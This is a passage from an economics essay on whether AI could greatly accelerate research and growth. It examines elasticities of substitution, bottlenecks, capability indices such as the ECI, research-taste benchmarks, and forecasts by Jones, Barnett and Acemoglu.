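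Amodei and Jones disagree mostly about how much of research AI can take over. Amodei does not assume that bottlenecks are weak. He imagines a virtual biologist who does everything a human biologist does, including running experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants, which in Jones's terms means a very high share of tasks is automated. He also expects AI to find ways around some of the limits over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with work on cells. In Jones's model, however, an experiment that an assistant has to do by hand is still a human task, even if an AI system designed it and interprets the result.

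How much research speeds up surely depends on the field. Jones expects superintelligent AI to accelerate progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Jones's preferred value, σ = 0.5, comes mainly from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, published by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones in 2019. They estimated a production function of this kind separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that tasks were complements in every field and that the median estimate of ρ was about −1.

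However, the study compared research done with different people, not different machines. Jones mentions this in a footnote and replies that the same analytic principles apply. They do, but the value of σ may not carry over. Colleagues can often cover for one another, but statistical skill can't make up for a missing telescope, so bottlenecks between people and instruments could be stronger than those between people. On the other hand, if good researchers put less effort into projects with weaker colleagues, those projects will do badly, and the estimate will overstate how much of a bottleneck the weaker colleagues are. In either case, the differences between human researchers are tiny compared with a thousandfold gain in machine productivity.

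That matters because Jones's model lets the elasticity of progress with respect to intelligence vary but keeps σ the same for every pair of tasks and at every level of M. If σ were instead 0.5 until machines became ten times better than today's, and 0.9 from then on, the limit with no further automation would be about 7 instead of 2.25. If σ fell to 0.3 at the same point, the limit would be 2.1.

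In Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the harmonic average holds exactly. If one step takes up a third of a program's running time, making that step instantaneous speeds the program up 1.5 times. This is the fixed-input ceiling rather than Jones's 2.25, because a faster step does not free up money to speed up the others. The law also applies only if the program must still run every step as before, whereas researchers with a much better tool may change the steps.

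In the 2026 talk, Jones also said that calculations per dollar had grown by a factor of about 10^17 over the last five decades, while total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) had only tripled. This is good evidence that the elasticity was low on average, but weaker evidence that it fell. Even if computers caused all of that productivity growth, a constant elasticity of 0.028 would explain it. To tell a constant elasticity from a falling one, we would need to know how computing's share of costs changed over the period and how far computing spread to new tasks.

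Similarly, statistical software lets economists run a regression on a million observations in seconds, when doing it by hand would take a lifetime. Jones sees no sign that economic research now advances ten times as fast, though he concedes that it is hard to know how to measure this.

AlphaFold2 provides a better test because it suddenly made one well-defined task far cheaper. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released its predicted three-dimensional structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Until then, determining a single structure could take months or years of experiments and cost $100,000 or more. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no experimental structure before the release with proteins that already had one, for which the predictions added little. Basic research on the proteins without an earlier structure rose by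 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by more than 35 percent by 2024. Early-stage drug research on them showed no increase, although that estimate is noisy and covers only three years.

Experimental work on protein structures did not decline either. Many researchers used the predictions as starting templates for interpreting their own X-ray data. For proteins with no close relative whose structure had been solved, researchers became 21 percentage points more likely to use a template, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026). Hill and Stein caution that this continued experimental work may be inefficient, since established scientists may prefer to keep doing what they trained for.

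These results fit Jones's account of bottlenecks well, but they are consistent with more than one value of σ. Suppose the number of papers measures progress and structures have become free. At σ = 0.5, the model then predicts a rise of 16 to 25 percent if finding structures had accounted for 7 to 11 percent of research costs. At σ = 0.9, it predicts a rise in the same range if that share was about 2 percent. The comparison also measures relative activity, so some of the increase may be research that shifted from other proteins.

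Evidence on AlphaFold2's effect on applied research is mixed. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold2 as typical work in structural biology, and that patents are also more likely to cite it. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* described the effect on applied innovation as moderate and mixed, since other frontier advances in structural biology often had a similar impact. It suggested that five years may be too short to see the applications, or that AlphaFold2 addresses too small a part of the work. If more time is all that's needed, drug research should eventually speed up without any further advance in AI, but if AlphaFold2 does too little of the work, drug research will stay slow until machines take over more of the other steps.

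Jones proposes measuring the three quantities directly with AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. One of them, PaperBench, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Researchers could record which tasks AI does more cheaply than people, which gives γ and the cost advantage C. They could then vary the quality of the work on some tasks and measure the effect on the final result, which gives σ. They would not have to wait for a new AlphaFold, and they could vary the quality of machines' work as well as people's. However, they could only test machine work up to the quality of the best available today, not work a thousand times better.

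## Intelligence has no natural unit

A one percent increase in intelligence has no clear meaning, unlike a one percent increase in researchers or chips, which a laboratory can count. Jones avoided this problem by defining machine intelligence as output per dollar on research tasks, but nobody has measured that for most tasks. Forecasters usually start from an index of test scores instead, so the elasticity depends on the scale chosen for the index.

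Suppose the pace of research P is the square root of an index I of machine intelligence, so its elasticity with respect to I is 0.5 everywhere. Another team publishes the same results as J = I². Now P = J^0.25, and the elasticity is still constant but half as large. If the team publishes J = e^I instead, the elasticity is 0.5/ln J, which falls by 90 percent as I goes from 1 to 10. Even with J = I + 10, which only adds ten points to every score, the elasticity falls from 5.5 to 1 over the same range. All four indices rank the machines identically, and the choice of index doesn't change how fast the machines do research.

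The elasticity of research pace with respect to a new index of intelligence is the old elasticity multiplied by the elasticity of the old index with respect to the new one. That second factor is constant only if a power function links the two indices. If research always speeds up as intelligence rises, some index will make the elasticity constant. For example, using the pace of research as the index gives an elasticity of 1 everywhere. A claim that research has a constant elasticity with respect to intelligence is therefore meaningless without a specified index.

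### The Epoch index and the time horizon

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model of capability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, gets the score

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

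where α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. They then look for the values of C, D and α that best fit the published scores.

Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The origin and unit are therefore conventions, which Epoch AI sets by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

We also cannot use the scores to choose between C and its exponential. If X = e^C and Z = e^D, the formula becomes X^α / (X^α + Z^α), which predicts exactly the same scores. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the ECI as their measure of capability. This seems sensible, because moving Epoch's origin then only multiplies capability by a constant, and changing the unit only raises it to a power. Neither affects whether an elasticity is constant, but the unit does affect its size. If the two reference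 models were 40 points apart instead of 20, every elasticity with respect to capability would halve.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability in a more familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon is roughly linear in C (R² = 0.85). When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. While that relationship lasts, the horizon is a power of the exponential of the ECI, so an elasticity that is constant for one of these two measures is also constant for the other.

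The table shows an imaginary laboratory whose research pace doubles with every five points of ECI.

| Measure of intelligence | Elasticity of research pace at ECI 150 | At ECI 170 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 20.8 | 23.6 |
| ECI minus 100 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| Exponential of ECI | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Time horizon | 1 | 1 |

Hours are a natural unit of time, but a model with a two-hour horizon is not obviously twice as intelligent as one with a one-hour horizon. The horizon may also stop tracking the ECI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate coding and AI research, allows the horizon to become infinite once AI outperforms people at tasks of every length. If the horizon became infinite at a finite ECI, the elasticity of research with respect to the horizon would fall to zero as the ECI approached that value, even if research kept responding to the ECI as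 before.

### What does not depend on the scale

Capability is often only an intermediate step in a calculation, and then the choice of scale for it does not affect the result. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a developer needs to train a model of given capability) affects capability, and how capability affects research effort. They estimate that one percent more efficiency raises the exponential of the ECI by about 6.5 percent. For the imaginary laboratory, the elasticity of research effort with respect to that exponential is 0.14, so the product of the two elasticities is 0.14 × 6.5, or about 0.9. The product is also about 0.9 when capability is measured by the ECI itself (20.8 × 0.043 at 150 points) or by the time horizon (1 × 0.9).

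*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses real data to estimate how fast AI models lose demand as the frontier advances. It multiplies the effect of capability on demand by the growth of frontier capability. When the ECI replaces the paper's own index, the effect rises from 1.85 to 2.05 and the growth falls from 1.24 to 1.16, but the estimated rate of demand loss changes by only three percent. Algebra did not guarantee this agreement, because the two indices use different benchmarks.

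The scale does matter for whether capability itself is accelerating. The answer depends partly on a superelasticity, the percentage change in an elasticity when an input rises by one percent. Cunningham and colleagues put the superelasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency near zero, because the ECI has risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Their estimate measures capability by the exponential of the ECI. If capability is measured by the ECI itself, the elasticity is 6.5 divided by the index, so it falls as models improve and the superelasticity is negative. When the ECI climbs steadily, its exponential grows at a constant percentage rate, while the percentage growth of the ECI itself slows.

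Research output needs a scale too. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, on eight machine-learning tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and a second model wrote the code. They scored the same runs in two ways:

- By how much less computing a model needed than the best human attempt to reach the same result, taste doubled every 3 months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.
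- By the quality of the final result, taste doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

On the computing measure, taste doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI before the break and every 4.6 points after it. The elasticity with respect to the exponential of the ECI therefore rose from 0.04 to 0.15. The final results alone show no break.

### Averaging benchmark tasks

Combining several tasks into one score also requires a functional form. Tasks are perfect substitutes in a simple average, since ten points gained on one make up for ten points lost on any other. Other averages correspond to lower elasticities of substitution between tasks. In the next table, a steady model scores 60 on each of four tasks, while an uneven one scores 95 on three and 5 on the last.

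| Average | Steady model | Uneven model | Uneven model's gain if its 5 becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (σ infinite) | 60 | 72.5 | 2% |
| Geometric (σ = 1) | 60 | 45.5 | 19% |
| Harmonic (σ = 0.5) | 60 | 17.3 | 76% |
| Worst task only (σ = 0) | 60 | 5 | 100% |

The uneven model scores higher on the simple average and lower on all the others. If each score is the chance of getting a task right, and a project fails when any of the four tasks fails, the steady model succeeds 13 percent of the time and the uneven one 4 percent. A lot of research is like this, since one unnoticed bug can ruin an experiment. For such work, a simple average overstates what an uneven model can do and leaves out most of the benefit of fixing its weakness.

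Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contrasts this "weakest link" view with a "strongest link" view, in which there are several routes to better AI and only one has to work. Some research may fit the second view, in which case the best score would matter most.

Jaffe and Sherburn use a geometric average across tasks, so a single zero would make the average zero. To avoid this, they assign 0.01 in their measure of final results to any task on which no run beat a naive baseline. The choice of 0.01 is a judgement call. If they had used 0.001, each failed task would have lowered a model's average by a further 25 percent, and growth since the early models, which presumably failed more often, would look faster.

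The ECI lets strong results on some benchmarks offset weak results on others, even though it is not a simple average. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture a model's abilities. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. A high ECI also does not guarantee competence at a whole job. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch tried six models on its own real work in November 2026, including the two with the highest ECI, and none met its standard for employees.

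### From the median researcher to the best

Forecasting advanced AI requires knowing how research responds to intelligence beyond that of any person, and there is little evidence even within the human range. *Nonlinear Effects of Cognitive Ability on Economic Productivity* compared countries and found that productivity rises faster at higher levels of student test scores. But countries differ in many other ways, and the curve could become a straight line if the test's designers spaced the top scores further apart.

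Pay is another hint. Epoch AI estimates that star AI researchers may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc in the field, but it calls vastly superior skill the "naive explanation" for the gap.

The most direct figure comes from *Takeoff Forecast*, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and 3.25 times for research taste alone, leaving out engineering skill. These are guesses about a hypothetical company from a very small group of friends, but the respondents had seen both kinds of researcher at work, and I know of no better figure.

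### Past the best human

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the gap between the median and the best researcher as a unit of intelligence. They define a "superintelligent AI researcher" as two such gaps above the best human. They assume that each gap multiplies the speed of progress by 3.25, so two gaps multiply it by about 10. In their forecast, AI that matches the best human researcher but works faster and in many copies speeds up progress 25 times, so the superintelligent researcher speeds it up 250 times. The AI Futures Model still defines its milestones beyond the best human as multiples of this gap. The AI Futures Project says that many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses.

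This choice of unit still leaves the problem of scale. If a gap is defined as a 3.25-fold increase in research speed, then two gaps multiply research speed by 3.25², but we still don't know how much AI progress it takes to cross them. If a gap is defined as a distance on some test of ability, we need evidence that equal distances keep multiplying research speed by the same factor.

The main argument for extending the slope is that nothing suggests the best humans are near a limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sharp diminishing returns at the top of the human range, and it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the best person alive. The best chess programs, for example, play far better than any human ever has. The argument is a good reason to expect some gain beyond the human range, but it does not show that the gain per gap stays at 3.25.

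They also speculate that with a thousand or a million Earths, someone would have about ten times the research taste of today's best. Their own assumptions seem to give a smaller figure. They assume that researchers' abilities are lognormal (the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve). If the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.25 times the median's taste, the best of a billion has about ten times the median's taste, which is only three times that of today's best. Having ten times the taste of today's best would take roughly two more steps of 3.25 times, which only about one researcher in 10^20 would reach. No human data could test the curve that far out, and they call this part of their argument "highly speculative".

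TasteVal now provides some measurements near the top of the human range. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the best expert attempt, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Taste on this measure grew faster as models approached and passed the experts. However, the baseline was the best of a few attempts per task, not the best researcher in the world, and the tasks came with quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though that result is uncertain with so few tasks. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, and none of the experts' submissions did either.

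Models are weaker at other parts of taste. On TASTE, a 2026 Anthropic test of predicting which safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer, human experts scored 77 percent and nearly all leading models did no better than chance.

The forecasts are very sensitive to this slope. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the AI Futures Model's figure of about 8 ECI points per doubling of taste with their own figure of 4.6, the probability of a "taste-only singularity" rose from 51 to 88 percent. In this scenario, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. They describe the result as a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend since December 2025 continues and that the untested parts of taste improve just as fast.

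Researchers also disagree about how taste enters the production function. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that choosing experiments that are N times as valuable makes progress N times as fast, regardless of the rest of the research process. This gives taste an elasticity of 1 at every level. This assumption is plausible for modest gains, because a better choice of experiment raises the value of all the coding and computing that go into it. In Jones's model, choosing experiments would be one group of tasks among many, so the elasticity would start below 1 and fall as taste improved.

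## Why an average over many industries changes as its parts change

Jones's model gives every pair of research tasks the same σ, the elasticity of substitution. In a real economy, some firms can easily swap one input for another and others hardly can, and customers can also switch between firms. A single production function for the whole economy represents all this substitution with one σ. Baqaee and Farhi (2018) show in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* how to derive that σ from the behaviour of individual producers. The result is a weighted average whose weights shift as one input becomes more abundant.

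### Substitution within firms and between them

When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, each factory replaces some of its workers with machines. Factories that already rely on machines also gain a cost advantage, so they take customers from the others. This shift in customers raises the economy's ratio of capital to labour even if no factory changes its methods.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, combine the two effects in one formula. In its simplest version,

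σ = (1 − χ)σ_f + χε,

where σ_f is the elasticity of substitution inside each firm and ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how readily customers switch between firms. The weight χ depends on how much firms differ:

χ = Σ w_i(s_i − s)² / [s(1 − s)].

Here s_i is capital's share of firm i's spending on capital and labour, w_i is the firm's weight in total spending, and s is capital's share overall. If all firms use the same mix of inputs, χ is zero and customers' choices make no difference to σ. If some firms use only capital and the rest only labour, χ is 1 and all substitution happens between firms. With two firms, a and b, χ reduces to w(1 − w)(s_a − s_b)² / [s(1 − s)], where w is firm a's weight.

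Oberfield and Raval applied a fuller version to American manufacturing, using census records of more than 180,000 plants a year. In 1987 the average σ inside a plant was 0.43 and χ averaged about 0.1. The elasticity of substitution between plants was about 2.9, after allowing for the materials that plants buy. The average industry's σ was therefore about 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68, and switching between industries raised the figure for all manufacturing to 0.72.

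The average σ fell from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. About half of the decline came from customers becoming less willing to switch between plants, and σ within plants also fell. If a third of spending goes to the growing input and the other input is fixed, the ceiling on output is 2.8 times today's level at σ = 0.72 and 1.6 times at σ = 0.54. A forecaster using the 1987 σ would therefore have set the ceiling too high for 2007, even if the 1987 measurement was perfect.

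Changes in the mix of plants moved the aggregate elasticity, σ, only slightly. When Oberfield and Raval held every other elasticity at its 1997 value and let only the mix vary, σ fell from 0.60 in 1972 to 0.54 in 2007. That is reassuring for forecasts over a few decades of ordinary growth. But neither input became a thousand times more abundant relative to the other in that period, so we would not expect the weights in the average to have moved far.

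### Rigid plants in a flexible economy

The σ of the whole can also be far from the σ of any part. In 1955 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that an economy of plants that cannot substitute one input for another, each with a σ of zero, can have a Cobb-Douglas production function overall, with a σ of 1.

In a simplified economy where labor is the only variable input, 100 plants can each make one unit of output. The first needs one worker, the second needs two, and so on up to the hundredth, which needs 100. If the most efficient plants open first, 55 workers can run ten plants, 210 can run twenty and 820 can run forty. Each doubling of output takes about four times as many workers, so the economy's output elasticity with respect to labor is about one half, even though extra workers add nothing at a plant that already has enough.

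The elasticity stays at one half as long as there are more plants to open, each slightly less efficient than the last. With 5,050 workers, all 100 plants are running and the elasticity drops to zero. The earlier data would show no sign of this drop, since the curve follows a power function almost exactly until the plants run out.

Houthakker's result requires plants' productivities to follow Pareto distributions, in which the number of plants at or above a given productivity level falls by a fixed proportion each time that level doubles. Oberfield and Raval measured the differences between plants directly because, as they point out, economists have known since 1968 how sensitive the result is to this assumption.

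DeCanio (2016), in *Robots and humans*, used Houthakker's method to study how AI affects wages. He fitted several distributions to data on American productivity and found that more AI would lower wages if σ between human and robotic labour was above about 1.9. The distributions describe existing firms, so the threshold might differ in an economy where most labour was robotic.

### Barnett's forecast for remote work

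Matthew Barnett's *Consequences of automating remote work* (Epoch AI, 2025) is one of the clearest forecasts based on an economy-wide σ. Barnett asked how much the US economy would grow if AI could do all remote work (anything a person can do from home with a computer and an internet connection) while physical jobs still needed people. He used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US database of occupations, and it labelled 34 percent of them as remote.

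Barnett then put remote labour R and non-remote labour N into a CES function and treated automation as a huge increase in R. A rise of 100 to 1,000 times would correspond to tens of billions of digital workers. Fitting the function to American data since 2008 gave σ = 12.9, a number he warned readers to take "with a huge grain of salt". His optimistic scenario used σ = 10 and his pessimistic one σ = 0.5.

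With N fixed, a thousandfold rise in R multiplies output by about 300 in the optimistic scenario (σ = 10) and by 1.5 in the pessimistic one (σ = 0.5). Barnett also let half of the displaced remote workers move into non-remote jobs, which raises the pessimistic figure to nearly 2. He considered the optimistic scenario more likely and thought the economy would probably expand tenfold.

### The same starting σ with a ceiling at 2.3

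*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply from March 2025, argued that a σ of 10, even if correct, would not justify the optimistic forecast. It described an economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm. Both use remote and non-remote labour, but the accounting firm uses more remote labour. Consumers buy from both firms and can switch between them.

In the reply's most restrictive setting, remote labour makes up 75 percent of costs in accounting and 25 percent in bricklaying, and accounting has 34 percent of total spending. Inside each firm σ is 0.01, so the firm uses the two kinds of labour in nearly fixed proportions, but consumers treat the two products as almost interchangeable, with an elasticity of 44. The two-firm formula gives χ = 0.23, so the economy's σ is 0.77 × 0.01 + 0.23 × 44, or 10.1.

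When remote labour becomes more abundant, accounting benefits more than bricklaying. The price of accounting falls, consumers switch to it, and non-remote workers leave bricklaying to join it. The economy can absorb more remote labour as long as there are bricklayers left to move. But each extra remote accountant needs a nearly fixed amount of non-remote help, and only 15 percent of non-remote workers start in accounting. Once all non-remote workers are in accounting, it is about 6.8 times its original size and cannot grow further. Accounting began with 34 percent of spending, so total output is then about 0.34 × 6.8, or 2.3 times its starting level.

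With bricklaying gone, consumers no longer have two firms to switch between. The weight χ falls to zero, and the economy's σ becomes 0.01, the σ inside the accounting firm. The table shows how this economy changes as remote labour grows and compares it with a CES function that has the same initial σ and remote labour share.

| Remote labour (multiple of today's) | σ, two firms | Output, two firms | Output, constant σ |
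|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2.29 | 4.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.29 | 383 |

The two output columns agree to within half a percent until remote labour has quadrupled.

The constant-σ economy reaches 383 instead of Barnett's 300 because its initial share of remote labour is higher. The reply gives that share as 34 percent, but the settings it lists imply 42 percent. This error hardly affects the argument, because the ceiling would be about 2.6 if the share were 34 percent and σ were still 10.

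### How far the counterexample reaches

The reply shows that a high σ today is compatible with a low ceiling, but not that the real economy has one. Its settings are illustrative, and others with nearly the same initial σ lead to very large growth. In one example, non-remote labour makes up 1 percent of costs in accounting and 99 percent in bricklaying, σ inside each firm is again 0.01, and consumers' elasticity is 10, which gives an initial σ of 9.6. The reply reports that a thousandfold rise in remote labour then multiplies output by about 50, while an exact solution gives about 60. If σ inside the firms were 0.25 instead, output would be multiplied by about 230, not far below the constant-σ forecast.

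The difference between 2.3 and 60 comes mainly from accounting's need for non-remote labour. When firms are rigid and consumers switch freely, the ceiling is roughly

(1 − s) / (1 − s_a),

the non-remote share of costs in the whole economy divided by the same share in the most remote-intensive industry. This is 0.58/0.25 in the first setting and 0.66/0.01 in the second. An economy-wide σ contains neither number. To forecast the effect of automating remote work, it would help more to know how few physical workers the most computerised industries could manage with.

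Both settings are unrealistic about consumers, who end up buying only accounting and no new buildings. Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of demand between broad manufacturing industries at around 1, far below 10 or 44. The reply itself cites a calibration by Baqaee and Farhi with elasticities of 0.9 for consumers choosing between industries, 0.5 between primary inputs (such as labour) and intermediate ones, and 0.001 between different intermediate inputs.

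Those numbers support low forecasts, but for a different reason from the two-firm example. An average of elasticities that are all below 1 can't be 10. If the calibration is roughly right, σ between remote and non-remote labour is probably below 1 already, and the economy would run into a bottleneck without any collapse in σ. The collapse matters if Barnett's estimate for today is about right, so a lot depends on how accurate that estimate is.

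### What the pandemic measured

Most of the variation in Barnett's data comes from 2020, when about a third of American workers began working from home. Output fell about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected. Some of that fall was because millions of people stopped working altogether.

If a third of all workers had really moved from non-remote to remote tasks, starting from a 34 percent remote share, a CES function would predict a 33 percent fall in output at σ = 0.5 and a 2 percent fall at σ = 10. In that case, the mild recession would be good evidence of a high σ.

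But an accountant who works from home is doing the same tasks in a different place. The reply objects that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, so their success is little evidence about the tasks that didn't move. It adds that Barnett's fit leaves out the government stimulus that held up output. Both problems push the estimate of σ upwards. Barnett also mentions that official statistics may have missed a loss of quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

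Barnett anticipated part of the first objection, that output may have held up because a large share of tasks could already be done remotely, and not because σ was high. He argued that the distinction shouldn't matter much, since a larger remote share would also make automation more valuable. But it matters a great deal for a thousandfold increase. Even if remote tasks were 60 percent of the economy, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 with N fixed would be 2.5 times today's output, far below 300 times.

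His second piece of evidence doesn't rely on pandemic data. A review of 682 estimates of σ between skilled and unskilled labour found that most were between 1 and 3, and suggested a true value near 4 after correcting for publication bias. At σ = 4, a thousandfold rise in remote labour would still multiply output by about 240. This is better evidence than the 2020 data, but many skilled jobs, such as surgery, are not remote. The estimates also come from economies where the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers changed modestly.

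The pessimistic scenario also has weak support. Barnett took σ = 0.5 from studies of food and other goods, reasoning that few things are harder to replace than food. The reply traced the figure to research on inflation policy in developing countries, where it seems to be an educated guess rather than a measurement. Studies of how industries buy inputs from one another often find values much closer to zero, so 0.5 is a possible value for σ but not a convincing lower bound.

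Counting tasks treats them all as equally valuable, but remote-capable jobs pay better than average, so correcting for pay would help Barnett's argument. He cites an earlier study in which they make up 37 percent of American jobs and 46 percent of wages. With a 46 percent share instead of 34, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise from 1.5 to 1.9 before any workers changed jobs.

### Sales shares and Hulten's theorem

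Economists can calculate the effect of a small productivity change without an economy-wide production function. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a one percent rise in an industry's productivity raises total output by λ percent, where λ is the industry's sales divided by GDP. Sales to other firms count, because cheaper steel also makes cars cheaper, so the λs of all industries add up to more than 1. If the change is small enough, λ is sufficient to calculate its effect on output, however easy or hard it is to replace steel with something else.

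Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended the theorem to larger changes. If an industry's productivity rises to A times its old level, total output Y, as a multiple of its old level, is approximately

ln Y ≈ λ ln A + ½(dλ/d ln A)(ln A)².

The first term is Hulten's, and the second depends on how quickly the industry's sales share changes as it becomes more productive. Elasticities of substitution, links between suppliers and customers, and returns to scale all enter through the second term. It plays the same role as the curvature correction for a CES function, but for a network of many industries.

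Suppose an industry with sales of 5 percent of GDP doubles its productivity. Hulten's term alone gives a 3.5 percent rise in output. If the industry's sales share fell steadily to 3 percent as productivity doubled, as happens when customers spend less on something that has become cheap, output would rise by 2.8 percent. If the share grew instead, output would rise by more than 3.5 percent. The second-order formula is also an approximation around today's economy, and it would not have revealed the ceiling in the two-firm example, where nothing unusual happens to output until remote labour has quadrupled.

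### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem to estimate AI's effect on productivity. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cut costs by 15 percent on tasks worth 5 percent of GDP, productivity would rise by about 0.8 percent. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, Acemoglu forecasts that AI will raise American GDP by less than 2 percent over ten years.

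The next table shows when such a sum is accurate. It gives output, as a multiple of today's, after the cost of tasks worth 5 percent of GDP falls by various amounts, assuming workers and capital can move freely to wherever they are most useful.

| Cost reduction | First-order sum | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 1.008 | 1.008 | 1.009 |
| 50 percent | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 90 percent | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
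| 99.9 percent | 1.41 | 1.10 | 51 |

For savings of 15 percent, the choice of σ changes the answer by about a tenth of a percentage point, so critics of Acemoglu's low figure would do better to question his inputs than his method. The sum is still a fair guide at 50 percent. Once costs fall by 90 percent or more, it becomes unreliable, overstating the gain if the tasks are complements to the rest of the economy and greatly understating it if they are substitutes.

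The sum also includes only the tasks and savings that the forecaster puts into it. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, although even a moderate shift towards computing-heavy research might double productivity growth. If AI systems could do ten times as many tasks, the 5 percent share in the example would become 50 percent, and the first-order gain from the same 15 percent saving would be ten times as large, before accounting for σ.

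## When automation and new methods raise the elasticity

The measured σ was far too high in the accounting and bricklaying example, but local estimates can also be too low. A firm with far more of an input may adopt methods that make better use of it, and engineers may build machines for work that only people could do. Either change can turn an input that looks like a poor substitute today into a much better one.

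### Short-run and long-run substitution

A bakery with six bakers and three ovens gains little from a fourth oven next week. Over several years, it could move to a plant where two people run a whole line of ovens. Economists call capital putty-clay when a firm can choose how many workers a machine needs when it orders the machine, but not afterwards. In an economy with such capital, σ is low over a year and higher over a decade.

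Charles Jones generalised this idea in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (2003). Each production technique suits a particular ratio of capital to labour and works badly at other ratios, so σ within a technique is low. As capital per worker grows, firms switch to techniques that suit the new ratio. On logarithmic axes, each technique has its own curve, and the long-run production function is the envelope that touches each curve at that technique's best point.

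In the three-curve example, a thousandfold increase in capital raises output by only 50% if firms keep their old technique (the σ = 0.5 curve), but tenfold if they switch techniques (the Cobb-Douglas curve). Jones argues that estimates of σ mostly reflect the short run, so a forecaster who relied on them would predict a ceiling on output that doesn't exist in the long run.

The envelope is Cobb-Douglas only if ideas have a particular distribution. In Jones's model, research draws techniques at random. A technique's output per worker and its output per unit of capital follow independent Pareto distributions, so doubling either one makes a technique rarer by a fixed factor. If p is the Pareto exponent for output per worker and q the exponent for output per unit of capital, capital's long-run output elasticity is q/(p + q). Jones drew 300 techniques with p = 4 and q = 2, which should give an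 elasticity of one third, and the best of them lay along a line with a slope of 0.336.

*The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2005, the published version) defends the Pareto assumption on the grounds that models of this type need it to produce steady growth. That is a reason to use it in a model of the past two centuries, but it is little evidence about techniques nobody has found yet. The assumption that the two numbers are independent also matters. When *A new class of production functions* lets them depend on each other, the long-run function is no longer Cobb-Douglas and can have a σ above 1.

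The search for new techniques also limits how fast an economy can move along the envelope. With p = 4, the share of techniques that can use more than a given amount of capital per worker falls with the fourth power of that amount, so stretching the envelope to a thousand times as much capital per worker would take about a trillion times as many techniques. Until researchers found them, extra capital would add nothing to output, just as extra workers added nothing in Houthakker's economy once every plant was running. In Jones's main simulation, output per worker grows about 2 percent a year, and at that pace capital per worker takes some 350 years to rise a thousandfold. The stock of AI chips could grow that much in six years. AI might also speed up the search for techniques, but a long-run σ measured over the twentieth century doesn't capture that effect.

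Historically, output elasticities have changed when methods changed. Between 1960 and 1996, capital's share of income in American agriculture rose from 25 to 42 percent, while in motor vehicles it fell from 41 to 22 percent. For the whole economy, it rose only from 31 to 34 percent. If these shares are close to the output elasticities, then the national elasticity stayed nearly constant even though elasticities in individual industries changed substantially.

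### How automation shifts the weights

A new technique changes how people and machines work together on a job. Automation hands the job to the machine. Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, which Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, take as their starting point, shows the effect in its simplest form. Production consists of many tasks with a σ of 1 between them. Capital does a share γ of the tasks and labour does the rest, so that

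Y = A K^γ L^(1−γ).
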